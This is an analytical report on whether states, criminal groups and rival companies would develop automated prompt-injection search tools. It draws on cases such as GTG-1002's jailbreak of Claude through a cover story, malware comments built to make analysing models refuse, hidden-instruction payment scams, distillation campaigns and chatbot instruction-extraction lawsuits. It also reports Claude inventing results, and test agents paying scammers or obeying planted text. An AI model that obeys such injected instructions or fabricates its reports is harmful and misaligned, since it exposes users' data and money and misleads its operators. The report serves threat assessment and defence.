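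Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In September 2025 the company detected a group it calls GTG-1002 using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them. Its software split each attack into small jobs and passed them to many copies of Claude. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything.

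Outsiders have little to check this account against, because Anthropic named no victims and included no technical traces that other investigators could compare with their own records. Anthropic also sells Claude to defenders and recommends in the account that security teams use AI. It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, while MITRE, an American research organisation that catalogues attack methods, lists a "likely China nexus" actor.

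Even if the 80–90% figure is accurate, it is better evidence that the group saved a great deal of labour than that it could have done without skilled staff. Ordinary scanning software also runs for hours without supervision, and nobody credits it with most of an attack. In this attack, people still chose the targets, approved the break-ins and decided what to steal.

GTG-1002 jailbroke Claude, the model the group itself was using. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were carrying out defensive tests, and they gave it tasks that each looked harmless on their own. A persuasive story seems to have been enough. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they used software to search for the wording or tried to misdirect a victim's AI system.

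GTG-20006 came closer to automated attack discovery. Anthropic reports that the group's AI agents tested its malware against security products and rewrote it until no product detected it. An attacker could use the same loop against a mail assistant, testing emails on a copy of the assistant and rewriting them until one worked. The group therefore probably has the skills to search for attacks on AI systems, though there is no sign that it has done so.

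### A Russia-aligned attack on a model

UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that often targets transport and energy, put text meant for an AI model in its malware. *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the attack, which the Slovak security company ESET found on a target in Ukraine. The group used a script that downloads further malware. It wrote a request for help with making a nuclear weapon in a comment, which the computer ignores when it runs the script. The request was meant to make a model examining the script refuse to analyse the rest.

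This is roughly the reverse of a jailbreak, because the attacker wants the model to refuse a legitimate job. Safety training makes the trick possible, so a more cautious model might be easier to fool.

The trick also takes very little effort, because one sentence is enough and attackers can find it without search software. It should be easy to defend against too, because there are few innocent reasons for a script to mention nuclear weapons, and a security team can treat a refusal as a reason to look harder. ESET explained what the text was meant to do, but the public account does not show that it stopped anyone's analysis.

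UAC-0099 may have copied the idea from criminals. In June 2026 researchers found similar text about biological and nuclear weapons in malicious Python packages. Analysts had linked earlier attacks in the same series to the criminal group TeamPCP, but the code had since leaked, so others could have been using it. The security company Socket, quoted in The Hacker News, thought the text could disrupt weak systems that pass the start of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted. A state-aligned group that can copy a working trick from public malware has less need for its own research programme.

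### The case for building in-house

The argument that a state would build its own search software has five premises:

1. The state can hire people with the necessary skills.
2. It has more computing power than a gang or a rival company.
3. It needs secrecy, which other people's tools and models can't provide.
4. Its campaigns last long enough for a slow search to pay off.
5. It can use the same software against many targets.

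States have the staff to build these tools, but that no longer sets them apart. The Changsha group used AI agents to look for flaws in network appliances and tested the results on copies of the appliances in its laboratory. In one month, one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws that were previously unknown. If a group that includes undergraduates can do this, many organisations could search for prompt injections. Anthropic concludes that intent now distinguishes states from other attackers better than sophistication does. That conclusion rests on attackers whom Anthropic caught using its models, and the best state teams may not be among them.

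Computing power matters even less, because the published searches are cheap to run. A state could afford thousands of times as much, but it would struggle to use the extra money well unless it had stolen the weights of the closed models that companies like Pellworth rent.

Secrecy is a better reason for states to build these tools. A developer can see what its customers type, which is how Anthropic found GTG-1002 and how Google can watch hackers who use Gemini. An agency that used a rented model to write its attacks would risk revealing its targets and methods to the developer. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other suppliers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. Using open models has become easier: *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) cites recent research in which small models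 that people can run themselves achieved competitive results at breaking into test systems.

But an agency can get most of this secrecy without writing its own software, by running downloaded software and an open-weight model on its own computers. Writing its own wouldn't provide the rest, because it has to test an attack on a closed model against that model, where the developer can see the attempts. Spreading the attempts over many accounts, as some China-linked groups do for other purposes, makes them harder to connect but doesn't hide them.

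Public tools also help hide who is using them. If investigators find the same custom software in several break-ins, they can link the break-ins to each other and perhaps to an agency. Software that thousands of people have downloaded is much weaker evidence, so a state that wants to stay anonymous may be better off building little of its own. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools and put its own effort into connecting them.

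A long campaign could help a state copy its target's AI systems accurately. A spy who has been inside Pellworth's network for six months could read the mail assistant's instructions and permissions and make an exact copy to practise on. By then, though, the spy may already have the mail. The copy would mainly be useful for getting back in after losing access, or for reaching files that the compromised account can't open.

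Search software is also more valuable to a patient attacker than a stock of finished attacks. Pellworth's supplier can replace the model behind the assistant at any time, and a text that used to work may then fail. An attacker with the software can run the search again.

The premise about reuse comes down to arithmetic. Let F be the cost of building the software, c the cost of each use, and k the cost of reaching the same target by the usual methods. If both approaches are equally likely to succeed, building is cheaper over n targets when

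F + nc < nk, or n > F / (k − c)

Suppose a team and its test systems cost $1.5 million, each use costs $10,000 in staff time, and an ordinary intrusion costs $40,000. With these invented figures, building the tool saves money only if the state has more than 50 targets. If the state can adapt public software for $150,000 instead, it needs more than five.

Exposure could end the savings early. If each use has a 2% chance of revealing the method and making it useless, the method lasts 50 uses on average, which is only enough to break even in the first example. Search software may last longer. When a defender discovers an attack text, the attacker loses that text and perhaps similar ones, but can look for another, as GTG-20006 did with malware. If the developer trains its next model on the discovered attack, the new search becomes harder, but the software still has some value.

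Thousands of companies buy the same few assistants, so one good copy could help an attacker prepare for many targets. Maintaining such copies takes money, legal cover and people who can buy business software without attracting attention. A state is better suited to that work than to writing another search algorithm. Google Threat Intelligence Group has seen some hackers do something similar for ordinary software. They combined AI agents with deliberately vulnerable practice systems, apparently to make their exploits more reliable before using them.

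So states have a stronger case for building the practice systems than for building the search software. A state has good reasons to run models on its own computers and to keep private copies of popular AI products. It could then use public search software and improve it when it fell short, which would cost much less than writing new software.

### Cheaper ways in

Even a cheap search tool has to compete with methods that already work. According to Constantin, the NCSC's 2026 review found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with flaws in internet-facing systems, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or exploitation of remote-access services. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, complaining in June 2026 that many significant incidents are still possible "because the fundamentals are not in place".

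State groups rely on these methods too. GTG-20006 mostly got into cloud email by tricking people into approving a sign-in through a legitimate login process. It took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute, and then registered its own devices to keep its access. With that kind of access to Pellworth, the group would not need to manipulate the mail assistant. Anthropic says that none of the operations it describes depended on a technique wholly new to defenders. Happe and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the abuse reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in which attackers use models to speed up their existing work and rarely try anything novel.

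The 88% figure does not rule out rarer methods. It covers every kind of attacker, including ransomware gangs that make themselves known, and only includes incidents that someone noticed. A successful prompt injection might go unnoticed because it can look like an employee sending a file. The abuse reports also miss any state that uses its own computers to search for attacks.

An unusual attack can also expose a state's intentions. Suppose an agency emails Pellworth a hidden instruction to find the drawings of one submarine pump. If the attack fails, the email stays in the mailbox, and anyone who finds it learns what the sender was after. A phishing email gives away much less, and someone who signs in with a stolen password looks like an employee. The agency might accept the risk if it thought Pellworth kept no record of what its assistant reads and does, because then nobody would be likely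 to look for the email.

Attacks on AI systems make the most sense when the usual hacking methods fail. A defence ministry might give its staff physical security keys, fix software flaws within days and train everyone to recognise phishing, but also let an AI assistant read email from outside. Instructions planted in an email could then be the easiest way in. Such ministries are a small share of all targets, but they hold the kind of secrets a state would pay far more to obtain than a criminal could.

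### What governments expect

The NCSC's assessment of May 2025 contains the clearest official statement about attacks on AI systems. It lists direct and indirect prompt injection among the techniques that attackers can already use to get through an AI system into the wider network. The NCSC considers it almost certain that attackers will exploit AI systems connected to company data. The assessment draws on classified intelligence, so it may reflect unpublished cases. It does not attribute these techniques to any particular state or discuss software that searches for attacks.

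In the same assessment, the NCSC expected that only highly capable states would have the money, data and expertise to realise AI's full potential for hacking in the near term. Most other groups would adapt existing models. The NCSC also judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. Events have moved faster than this suggests. Happe and colleagues report that in July 2026 a language model carried out an entire ransomware operation, the first documented case, although it may not count as "advanced" by the NCSC's standard. If others can now do what was expected only of the best-equipped states, a state gains less of an advantage by building its own tools.

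The newer warnings are more urgent. Computer Weekly reported from a speech by Horne that hostile states were behind 200 attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure in the first five months of 2026. In its annual review, published in November, the NCSC judged it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028. It named China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure, and judged it highly likely that China intends to do so. In a December blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, the NCSC told all organisations that progress in frontier models has changed their risks.

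These forecasts concern AI as a weapon, and they could come true even if no state ever tried to misdirect a company's AI assistant. If they do come true, such attempts become more likely, because an agency that routinely runs AI agents against ordinary systems will already have the staff, computers and practice systems. Adding a copy of a popular mail assistant to its test targets would then be a small project.

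## Would organised criminals build or buy these tools?

Most criminals would buy or rent them. An intelligence service can pay a team for a year before seeing a result, but a criminal group usually relies on its current income. Criminal groups already get much of their software, stolen logins and money laundering from other criminals. It is less clear whether anyone will find it worthwhile to develop such tools for them, and that depends on whether manipulating AI systems is more profitable than manipulating people.

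### A trade of specialists

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how the trade in hacking tools developed. In the 1980s, small groups of enthusiasts wrote their own tools. Later, developers sold tools that were hard to use, and a second market grew up around helping customers use them. Developers then found they earned more by renting out the tools and the help together, a model known as cybercrime-as-a-service. Other groups specialised in breaking into companies and selling the access, or in renting out networks of hijacked computers.

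Suppose a gang wants to extort money from Pellworth. An access seller who broke in months ago sells the gang a working login, and a developer supplies ransomware in return for a share of the ransom. The gang, known as an "affiliate", uses both to copy Pellworth's files and lock its computers. A launderer then turns the ransom into money that the others can spend. None of them needs to understand the others' jobs. TeamPCP's partnerships with extortion gangs follow the same pattern.

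Software that searches for prompt injections would fit easily into this chain. A developer would maintain it, and affiliates would send out the attacks it found. Access sellers might also begin to sell stolen prompts. Riley (2026), in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, reports several extortion cases in which attackers took companies' prompts along with their AI models and source code. If an intruder copied the instructions of Pellworth's mail assistant, another criminal could use them to build the realistic test copy that a search needs.

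Hughes and colleagues argue that the criminal underground rarely invents new kinds of attack because it lacks research funding, research skills and outside investors. New methods mostly come from academics, security companies and governments, and criminals are good at turning them into businesses. Their lack of invention matters less here because academics have already published the search methods and much of the code. Criminal developers would still need to make a research program work on the assistants that companies use and provide customer support, but they have plenty of practice at that kind of work.

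The study covers forums and chat channels and, by design, excludes the most serious organised crime groups. By RAND's estimate, a well-known criminal group can spend far more on one operation than the published searches cost. Such a group could build its own software in private and would have no reason to mention it on a forum.

### What is for sale

Proofpoint found generators of hidden instructions on criminal forums, priced from about $150 a month. They are the closest thing to a commercial prompt-injection product. One version targets calendar invitations. Some calendars add an invitation before anyone has accepted it, so an assistant that summarises the day's meetings may read the hidden text without the employee doing anything. Sellers also plan to put instructions in online advertisements, which would carry them into web pages that the criminals don't control.

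These methods may not work well. Proofpoint calls them experimental and has not seen criminals use hidden email instructions regularly or on a large scale. Its researchers thought it debatable whether an agent would even process the text in one sample PDF, because of where the generator had put it. Antivirus products found nothing wrong with the same file. A seller could advertise that result, but it is not evidence that an agent would obey the text.

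These generators seem to put an instruction into a ready-made template. The customer finds out whether the attack works by sending it. A template also loses value as more people rent it, because every subscriber's failed attempts give defenders another chance to recognise it, and one update to a popular assistant could make it useless to all of them at once. Software that searched for a new attack for each customer would be less exposed to both problems, so a developer could reasonably charge more for it.

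Proofpoint describes no product that tries its attacks on a model and improves them. The closest evidence is in *From Jailbreaks to Agentic Attacks*, by the security company Bitsight, which reports that jailbreaks are turning into repeatable workflows with testing and retries, a crude form of automated search. But a criminal who jailbreaks a chatbot sees each reply immediately, whereas a stranger who emails Pellworth's mail assistant doesn't see how it responded. One of Bitsight's researchers expects the next phase to depend less on finding one perfect jailbreak than on what happens when agents read untrusted content.

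Criminals can already rent automated tools that search ordinary computers for weaknesses. In *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, Pogorelec (2026) describes MONST3R-AI, an "autonomous penetration testing platform" on a restricted forum. The buyer enters a list of targets and a spending limit, and an AI agent running on access keys stolen from other companies scans the targets. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 machines, a figure that Bitsight could not verify. A product for attacking mail assistants could have a similar control panel, but unlike a scanner of ordinary servers, it would need test copies of the assistants.

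*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an earlier survey, collected 16,106 listings from three forums and found only 32 about "uncensored" models, which lack the usual refusals. Twenty of these promoted applications built on such models, for purposes such as writing malicious code and erotic role-play. In the other 12, skilled users explained how to build one at home. The survey searched for the names of uncensored models, so it would have missed an injection generator that didn't mention one, and its 2025 findings cannot settle what is on sale now. Still, the public evidence suggests that criminals can rent injection templates and automated scanning separately, and that nobody openly sells the two combined.

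### Sellers and their claims

A buyer also risks being defrauded by the seller. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) reports that the creator of WormGPT, a criminal chatbot, shut it down in August 2023, but other sellers kept using the name. According to the security company, the modern versions share no code with the original and are often just an interface to a commercial model such as Grok, with instructions meant to get round its safety training. Rapid7 describes many smaller brands as "scam-of-the-month" services. Pogorelec reports that a breach of one WormGPT service in 2026 exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription levels of about 19,000 users.

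Sophos' *AI in the underground* gives similar examples from the first months of 2026. One seller advertised an updated version of Cobalt Strike, an established tool for controlling hacked computers, with a connection to Claude. Sophos' researchers thought such additions mostly made existing work more convenient. On another forum, the administrator announced a tool for disguising malware in almost the same words as a public post from the day before. The researchers did not test the products, so some may work as advertised.

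More advertising is therefore weak evidence of more capability. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports on a surge in AI-powered crime tools on the dark web, as described by Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon. Pogorelec cites Bitsight's count of forum posts, in which mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and a common standard for connecting models to tools rose by 67% between February and August 2026. The count combines the three topics, and a post asking what prompt injection is counts as much as one selling it.

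Forums deal with dishonest sellers through measures such as customer reviews and arbitration. Sophos mentions a seller of an AI malware tool who was named in several complaints, all apparently resolved. But a good reputation for stealing card numbers isn't much evidence of skill with language models. A careful buyer would do better to rent a popular mail assistant and test the product on it. Few people would bother for a $150 subscription, but it would be sensible before buying a professional-grade criminal AI system, which Rapid7 says can cost thousands of dollars.

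Some groups would rather hire a specialist. Since January 2026, Sophos' researchers have seen more offers to employ or work with AI specialists, including advertisements for prompt engineers from people who already recruit programmers and con artists. A prompt engineer could write injections, run a romance-fraud chatbot or jailbreak a model so that it writes malware, so the advertisements are better evidence that these groups lack AI skills than of how they would use them.

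Other forum members doubt that AI is worth the effort, or fear that it will take their jobs. Sophos quotes sceptics who tell fellow members to rely on their own abilities. They have a point, at least about beginners, because Hughes and colleagues found that low-skilled criminals gained little from AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts already in circulation. The clearest effects were in businesses that were already heavily automated, such as running fake social media accounts and manipulating search results. An injection generator would appeal to a beginner only if it was as easy to use as the ready-made scripts and made money as quickly.

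### Does deceiving people still pay better?

Proofpoint suggests that criminals have been slow to attack AI systems because deceiving people still works, though it acknowledges that this is speculation. The FBI's figures are consistent with it. In 2025 the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints, with reported losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than the year before, according to EconoTimes' *Google Details AI-Driven Theft of Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). These totals include many kinds of internet crime, so they are better evidence of growth in internet crime overall than of growth in phishing.

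An invented example makes the comparison clearer. A criminal sends 10,000 emails containing hidden instructions. Of these, 5% reach an agent with the access and permissions the attack needs, 2% of the attacks on those agents succeed, and each success brings in $200:

10,000 × 5% × 2% × $200 = $2,000

The criminal could instead send 10,000 ordinary phishing emails. If these deceive 0.5% of the recipients and each victim loses $200, the result is:

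10,000 × 0.5% × $200 = $10,000

Phishing earns five times as much. The table shows how much each figure would have to change, with the others unchanged, for the two methods to earn the same.

| Figure | In the example | Where the methods tie |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that reach a suitable agent | 5% | 25% |
| Attacks on those agents that succeed | 2% | 10% |
| Proceeds of each successful injection | $200 | $1,000 |
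| People whom phishing deceives | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Cost of labour for each phishing victim | $0 | $160 |

Smaller changes are enough if they come together. If the first three figures all rose by about 71%, injection would catch up.

Companies largely control the first figure, and they raise it whenever they give an assistant more permissions. Pellworth's mail assistant can send files but can't pay anyone, so it would count as a suitable agent for someone stealing documents but not for someone stealing money. A criminal could also raise the figure by writing only to companies that use a vulnerable product, if there were a cheap way to identify them.

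Search software would change the success rate. The automated searches that Hofer and colleagues tested succeeded far more than 10% of the time against a small open-weight model, but less than 5% of the time against GPT-5. So search software might make these attacks more worthwhile than phishing when the target is a weak model, but not when it is a strong one. A tenfold advantage in a laboratory is also worth much less against a real deployment, because the attacker's text has to reach the model and the deployment has filters and permissions.

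The proceeds could change most quickly. One fraudulent invoice for $10,000, paid by an agent without anyone checking, would bring in as much as the whole phishing campaign. Criminals therefore have good reason to look first for agents that can pay bills, even if there are few of them. An accounts department would remove most of that incentive by requiring a person to approve new payees.

Many frauds require hours of conversation with each victim, while an agent that obeys an email needs no further persuasion. At $160 of labour per victim, the 50 phishing victims in the example would yield a profit of only $2,000. But AI is making this labour cheaper too. Sophos found advertisements for voice bots that conduct fraudulent phone calls. If the bots work well, they help phishing remain more profitable than attacking agents.

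The calculation also treats the two methods as alternatives, though a criminal can put both into one email. The visible text would be aimed at the employee and the hidden text at the assistant. At the example's rates, the combined campaign would bring in $12,000 for an extra $150 subscription. The danger is that hidden text makes a spam filter suspicious. If filters stopped a further share x of the emails, adding the injection would still pay as long as

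12,000 × (1 − x) − 150 > 10,000

which means that x must be below about 15%. Phishing can therefore remain far more profitable than injection without giving criminals much reason to avoid injection. This weakens Proofpoint's explanation somewhat. The scarcity of useful agents and the unreliability of the tools probably matter as well, and Proofpoint itself expects more attacks as companies deploy more AI applications.

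Based on the same numbers, a gang would probably rather rent search software than write it. If a search raised the success rate from 2% to 6%, the income from 10,000 emails would rise from $2,000 to $6,000, a gain of $4,000. If the software cost $40,000 to develop, one gang would need ten such campaigns to recover its money, and a change to the target's model might end the advantage before then. A developer who charged 50 gangs $400 a month would recover the same amount in two months. The developer would also have a more predictable income than the gangs and less contact with the victims.

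### Early attempts to take money from agents

Criminals have begun to try attacking AI agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes two campaigns. In the first, the attackers made a web page that looked like documentation for a Python package and pushed it up the search results, so that a coding agent looking for help might find it. In text hidden from human visitors, the page presented a $3 developer licence as the way to fix an error. The agent could pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, and would receive a fake access key in return. The attackers had ten repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, linked to similar websites on subjects from restaurant bookings to visas.

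The visible page offered people the same worthless licence, so these criminals were trying to deceive both people and agents. They also did not need to get an email past a filter, because the agents would come to the page.

There is no good evidence that any agent paid. The cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the scam asked for, and Zscaler's researchers think the attackers may have used it in earlier frauds. To test whether the trick could work, the researchers built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it with 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. Four models paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four are well behind the best models of late 2026. The researchers also gave the agent no spending limit, to measure the greatest possible exposure.

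At $3 each, the attackers would need 667 payments to earn $2,000. If 4 in 26 of the agents that read the page paid, as in Zscaler's test, about 4,300 agents able to spend money would have to read it. This estimate is rough because some models are far more popular than others, but it suggests the campaign was more an experiment than a business. The attackers may have chosen a low price because a company might let an agent spend $3 without approval.

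The second campaign tried to change what an agent recommended. The attackers imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and added hidden text claiming that their site was the official one. Zscaler tested the 26 models again, and none accepted the fake site when the researchers also supplied the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in a test that included other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it saw only the fake page. A user who logged in at a fake site that an agent recommended could lose far more than $3, although the criminals would still have to deceive that user.

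Neither campaign needed search software. The hidden text in the DeBank imitation followed a common pattern, and Zscaler found no sign that the attackers had tested different wordings on a model. Their simple attempt had a success rate of 4 in 26, so they might gain more by making more websites than by perfecting the text.

### What criminals have automated

Lack of ability does not hold the more skilled groups back. The AI-developed exploit against two-factor authentication that Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 came from well-known criminals working together. It relied on an exception that the administration tool's programmer had written to trust certain requests. Conventional scanners look for crashes and unsafe handling of input, so they tend to miss this kind of mistake, but a language model can compare what the code does with what its author seems to have intended.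 The analysts recognised the model's work partly by its textbook style and a severity score it had invented.

The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password, so the criminals would have needed a large supply of stolen logins, which other specialists sell. Google warned the software's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began.

A theft that Google made public on 8 September 2026 involved much more automation. Mandiant traced it to a suspected financially motivated attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud account. According to Riley, the attacker then gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt, a set of instructions for agents and some prepared playbooks. The resulting system scanned other organisations for weaknesses and collected thousands of passwords and keys in under six hours. It fixed its own technical problems and changed its internet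 address without an operator, and its traffic appeared to come from the organisation whose account had been taken over.

The attacker seems to have written very little software, since the main component was a chatbot meant for programmers. Google did not name the attacker or the organisation, or say what happened to the stolen credentials, so outsiders cannot judge how much the operation earned. Google also said at the time that it had not seen a fully autonomous real-world attack. In this case, a person had made the first break-in and written the instructions.

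Other criminals have automated the takeover of AI systems, again by ordinary means. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over models left open to the internet and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. The agent takes over the models for their computing power, which doesn't require misleading the owner's assistant or anyone else's. The zero-day exploit and the September credential theft did not involve manipulating a victim's model either. Those two cases, together with hacking frameworks such as ARTEX, show that criminals can assemble an automated attack quickly when the target is an ordinary computer.

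The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, who expects criminals to favour attacks that are faster than defenders can respond to. Prompt injection by email currently has the disadvantage of being slow, because the criminal has to wait for an employee to ask the assistant about the right message. An agent that reads every email on arrival and pays invoices without approval would remove the wait, and a gang could find out within minutes whether its attack had worked.

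## Would commercial rivals attack each other's AI systems?

Companies have planted instructions that favour their own products. Google and Anthropic say that companies have also copied competitors' models by questioning them in bulk. One company has sued three competitors over attempts to get information out of its chatbot. No public case shows a rival using software that searches for attacks, and most of this conduct didn't require such software.

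### What a rival could want

The operator's instructions are the easiest thing to ask for, because they sit in the same text as the visitor's question. Their value varies a lot. An instruction to be brief is useless to another pump maker, but if Pellworth had told its customer chatbot to offer up to 12% off when a visitor mentions a cheaper quote, both rivals and customers would want to know.

The data behind the chatbot could be worth more. Pellworth's order records show who buys its pumps, how often and with which spare parts. Pellworth's bids and product plans are mostly in staff mailboxes, so a rival who wanted them would have to misdirect the mail assistant, which is harder and much more clearly wrong.

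A rival might also want to copy the model's abilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group gives the example of a model tuned for financial analysis, which a competitor could query to build a similar product.

Seeking favourable treatment from customers' assistants is different because the rival needn't touch Pellworth's systems. If a water utility's buyer asks an assistant to name three reliable pump makers, the rival gains by being on the list, and Pellworth may never learn that it lost a sale.

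### From product testing to intrusion

| Conduct | What a rival might do | Likely legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Product testing | Ask Pellworth's chatbot about seals and compare the answers with its own chatbot's | Very little |
| Breach of terms | Collect ten thousand answers to train a model, against the website's terms | A contract claim |
| Manipulation | Trick the chatbot into revealing its instructions | A contract claim, and perhaps trade-secret or computer-misuse claims |
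| False identity | Register as a shipyard to see that shipyard's orders | A stronger computer-misuse claim, and possibly fraud |
| Intrusion | Email a hidden instruction that makes the mail assistant send out a bid | Computer-misuse and trade-secret claims, and possibly criminal charges |

The line between testing and manipulation is unclear. A chatbot may reveal part of its instructions to someone who only asked why it recommended a particular product. Companies also have good reason to compare how well different chatbots resist prompt injection, which they can test only by attempting it.

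OpenEvidence, an American company with a medical chatbot, considers it acceptable to test a competitor's chatbot by studying its answers, but not to extract the instructions behind them. It compares testing to buying a competitor's soda and tasting it, and prompt injection to sneaking onto the competitor's premises for the recipe. The analogy is imperfect because someone who types a misleading question into a chatbot uses the same interface as an ordinary user. The dispute is about whether that counts as breaking in.

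### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

In February 2025, OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot company then valued by investors at $1 billion, sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) accuses Pathway's chief medical officer of registering with the identification number of a health professional in Florida. Registered professionals can ask unlimited questions instead of the two a week allowed to the public. The officer then allegedly entered dozens of prompts meant to make the chatbot reveal its instructions, often adding the request to an ordinary medical question. OpenEvidence called the instructions its "crown jewels" and sued for trade-secret theft, computer misuse, breach of contract, bypassing copyright protections and unfair competition.

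Pathway Medical denied taking anything. According to its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the case rested on one 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept replying that the question was outside its scope. The officer, a Canadian doctor with no American identification number, had used his real name and email address. Pathway also alleged that an OpenEvidence engineer had posed as a physician to open a Pathway account, and argued that companies in this business often test each other's products. It pointed out that Anthropic publishes its system instructions.

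OpenEvidence could presumably read its chatbot's replies, yet its complaint quotes only the questions. It alleges the theft "on information and belief", a legal phrase for what a plaintiff suspects but does not know first-hand. The chat therefore probably revealed little. But OpenEvidence also suspected Pathway of using other accounts under false names, and it wouldn't have known which replies to check for those.

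Nothing alleged in the complaint would have required search software. A person could easily type two dozen prompts in 15 minutes, or about one every 37 seconds, and the prompts look like someone trying one idea after another by hand.

OpenEvidence filed two more lawsuits in June 2025. It settled one, against Veracity Health, that autumn, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). The other was against Doximity, which runs a professional network for clinicians. Doximity then bought Pathway, and in October OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway lawsuit to pursue the same allegations in the Doximity case, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports.

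Doximity's *Commitments and Contingencies*, part of its 2026 annual report, records that the combined case was narrower because OpenEvidence left out the trade-secret claim when it rewrote its complaint. In January 2026 the judge let the computer-misuse and contract claims go ahead, along with Doximity's counterclaims for false advertising and defamation. Such a ruling means only that the allegations, if true, would support a claim. *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the two companies settled in October, so the case ended without a trial on whether extracting a chatbot's instructions is computer misuse.

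### Copying a model by questioning it

Model extraction is the best-documented way companies exploit each other's AI systems on a large scale. In February 2026, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini display its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The range of questions suggested an attempt to reproduce that reasoning in languages other than English. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that Google's systems recognised the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning, but does not name the people responsible.

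Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published eleven days later, names three Chinese developers and accuses them of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | What Anthropic believes it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
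| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic linked the accounts to the developers through internet addresses and other data attached to the requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

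None of the three developers had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, for example when a developer makes a smaller version of its own model, and Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic's post gives totals and conclusions but no records that outsiders could check. The company also competes with these developers and uses the accusations to argue for controls on chip exports.

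The number of exchanges is stronger evidence against some of the developers than others. A laboratory that ran a 10,000-question test 15 times would send 150,000 prompts, so DeepSeek's total could come from product testing, and the case against it depends on the content of the prompts. Thirteen million exchanges are much harder to explain as testing. The 16 million exchanges average about 670 per account, which a busy programmer might send in a few weeks. This helps explain why a developer has to look for patterns across accounts.

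A thief who wants a model's weights has to get into the developer's network or recruit someone inside, and comes away with an exact copy. A company that uses extraction doesn't have to break in anywhere, but it gets only answers. It needs its own model, chips and engineers to use them, and ends up with an imperfect copy of the abilities it asked about. At an assumed two cents per exchange, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have cost $260,000, well within the $1 million budget that RAND attributes to industrial spies.

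The difference also matters to anyone who wants to attack the model later, because they could run a gradient search on the original only if they had stolen its weights.

Programs probably sent most of these prompts, but that isn't automated attack discovery. The senders mostly wanted to collect useful answers to questions that Claude or Gemini would answer for anyone. The attempts to obtain hidden reasoning come closer, because they were meant to get round a restriction. Neither Google nor Anthropic describes software that tested different wordings and improved the ones that worked.

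### Planted recommendations

Some companies have tried to influence their customers' AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts meant to do this, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. The companies were real businesses, including one that sells security products.

The method depends on two common features of AI assistants: links that open the assistant with a request already filled in, and memory that keeps facts about a user between conversations. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. When a visitor clicks it, the visitor's assistant opens with a request to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant follows the second request, it may still favour the company weeks later, when the visitor has forgotten the button.

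This bypasses training that teaches models to give untrusted text less weight, because the planted text arrives as the user's own request. An assistant can't easily tell that the user never read it.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many changed a recommendation. It found that success varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour reported earlier no longer worked in its own Copilot. Even so, the study is good evidence of what companies are willing to do. A planted recommendation has to name the company it benefits, so anyone who finds it knows whom to blame. These 31 companies either didn't expect anyone to look or thought of the practice as marketing.

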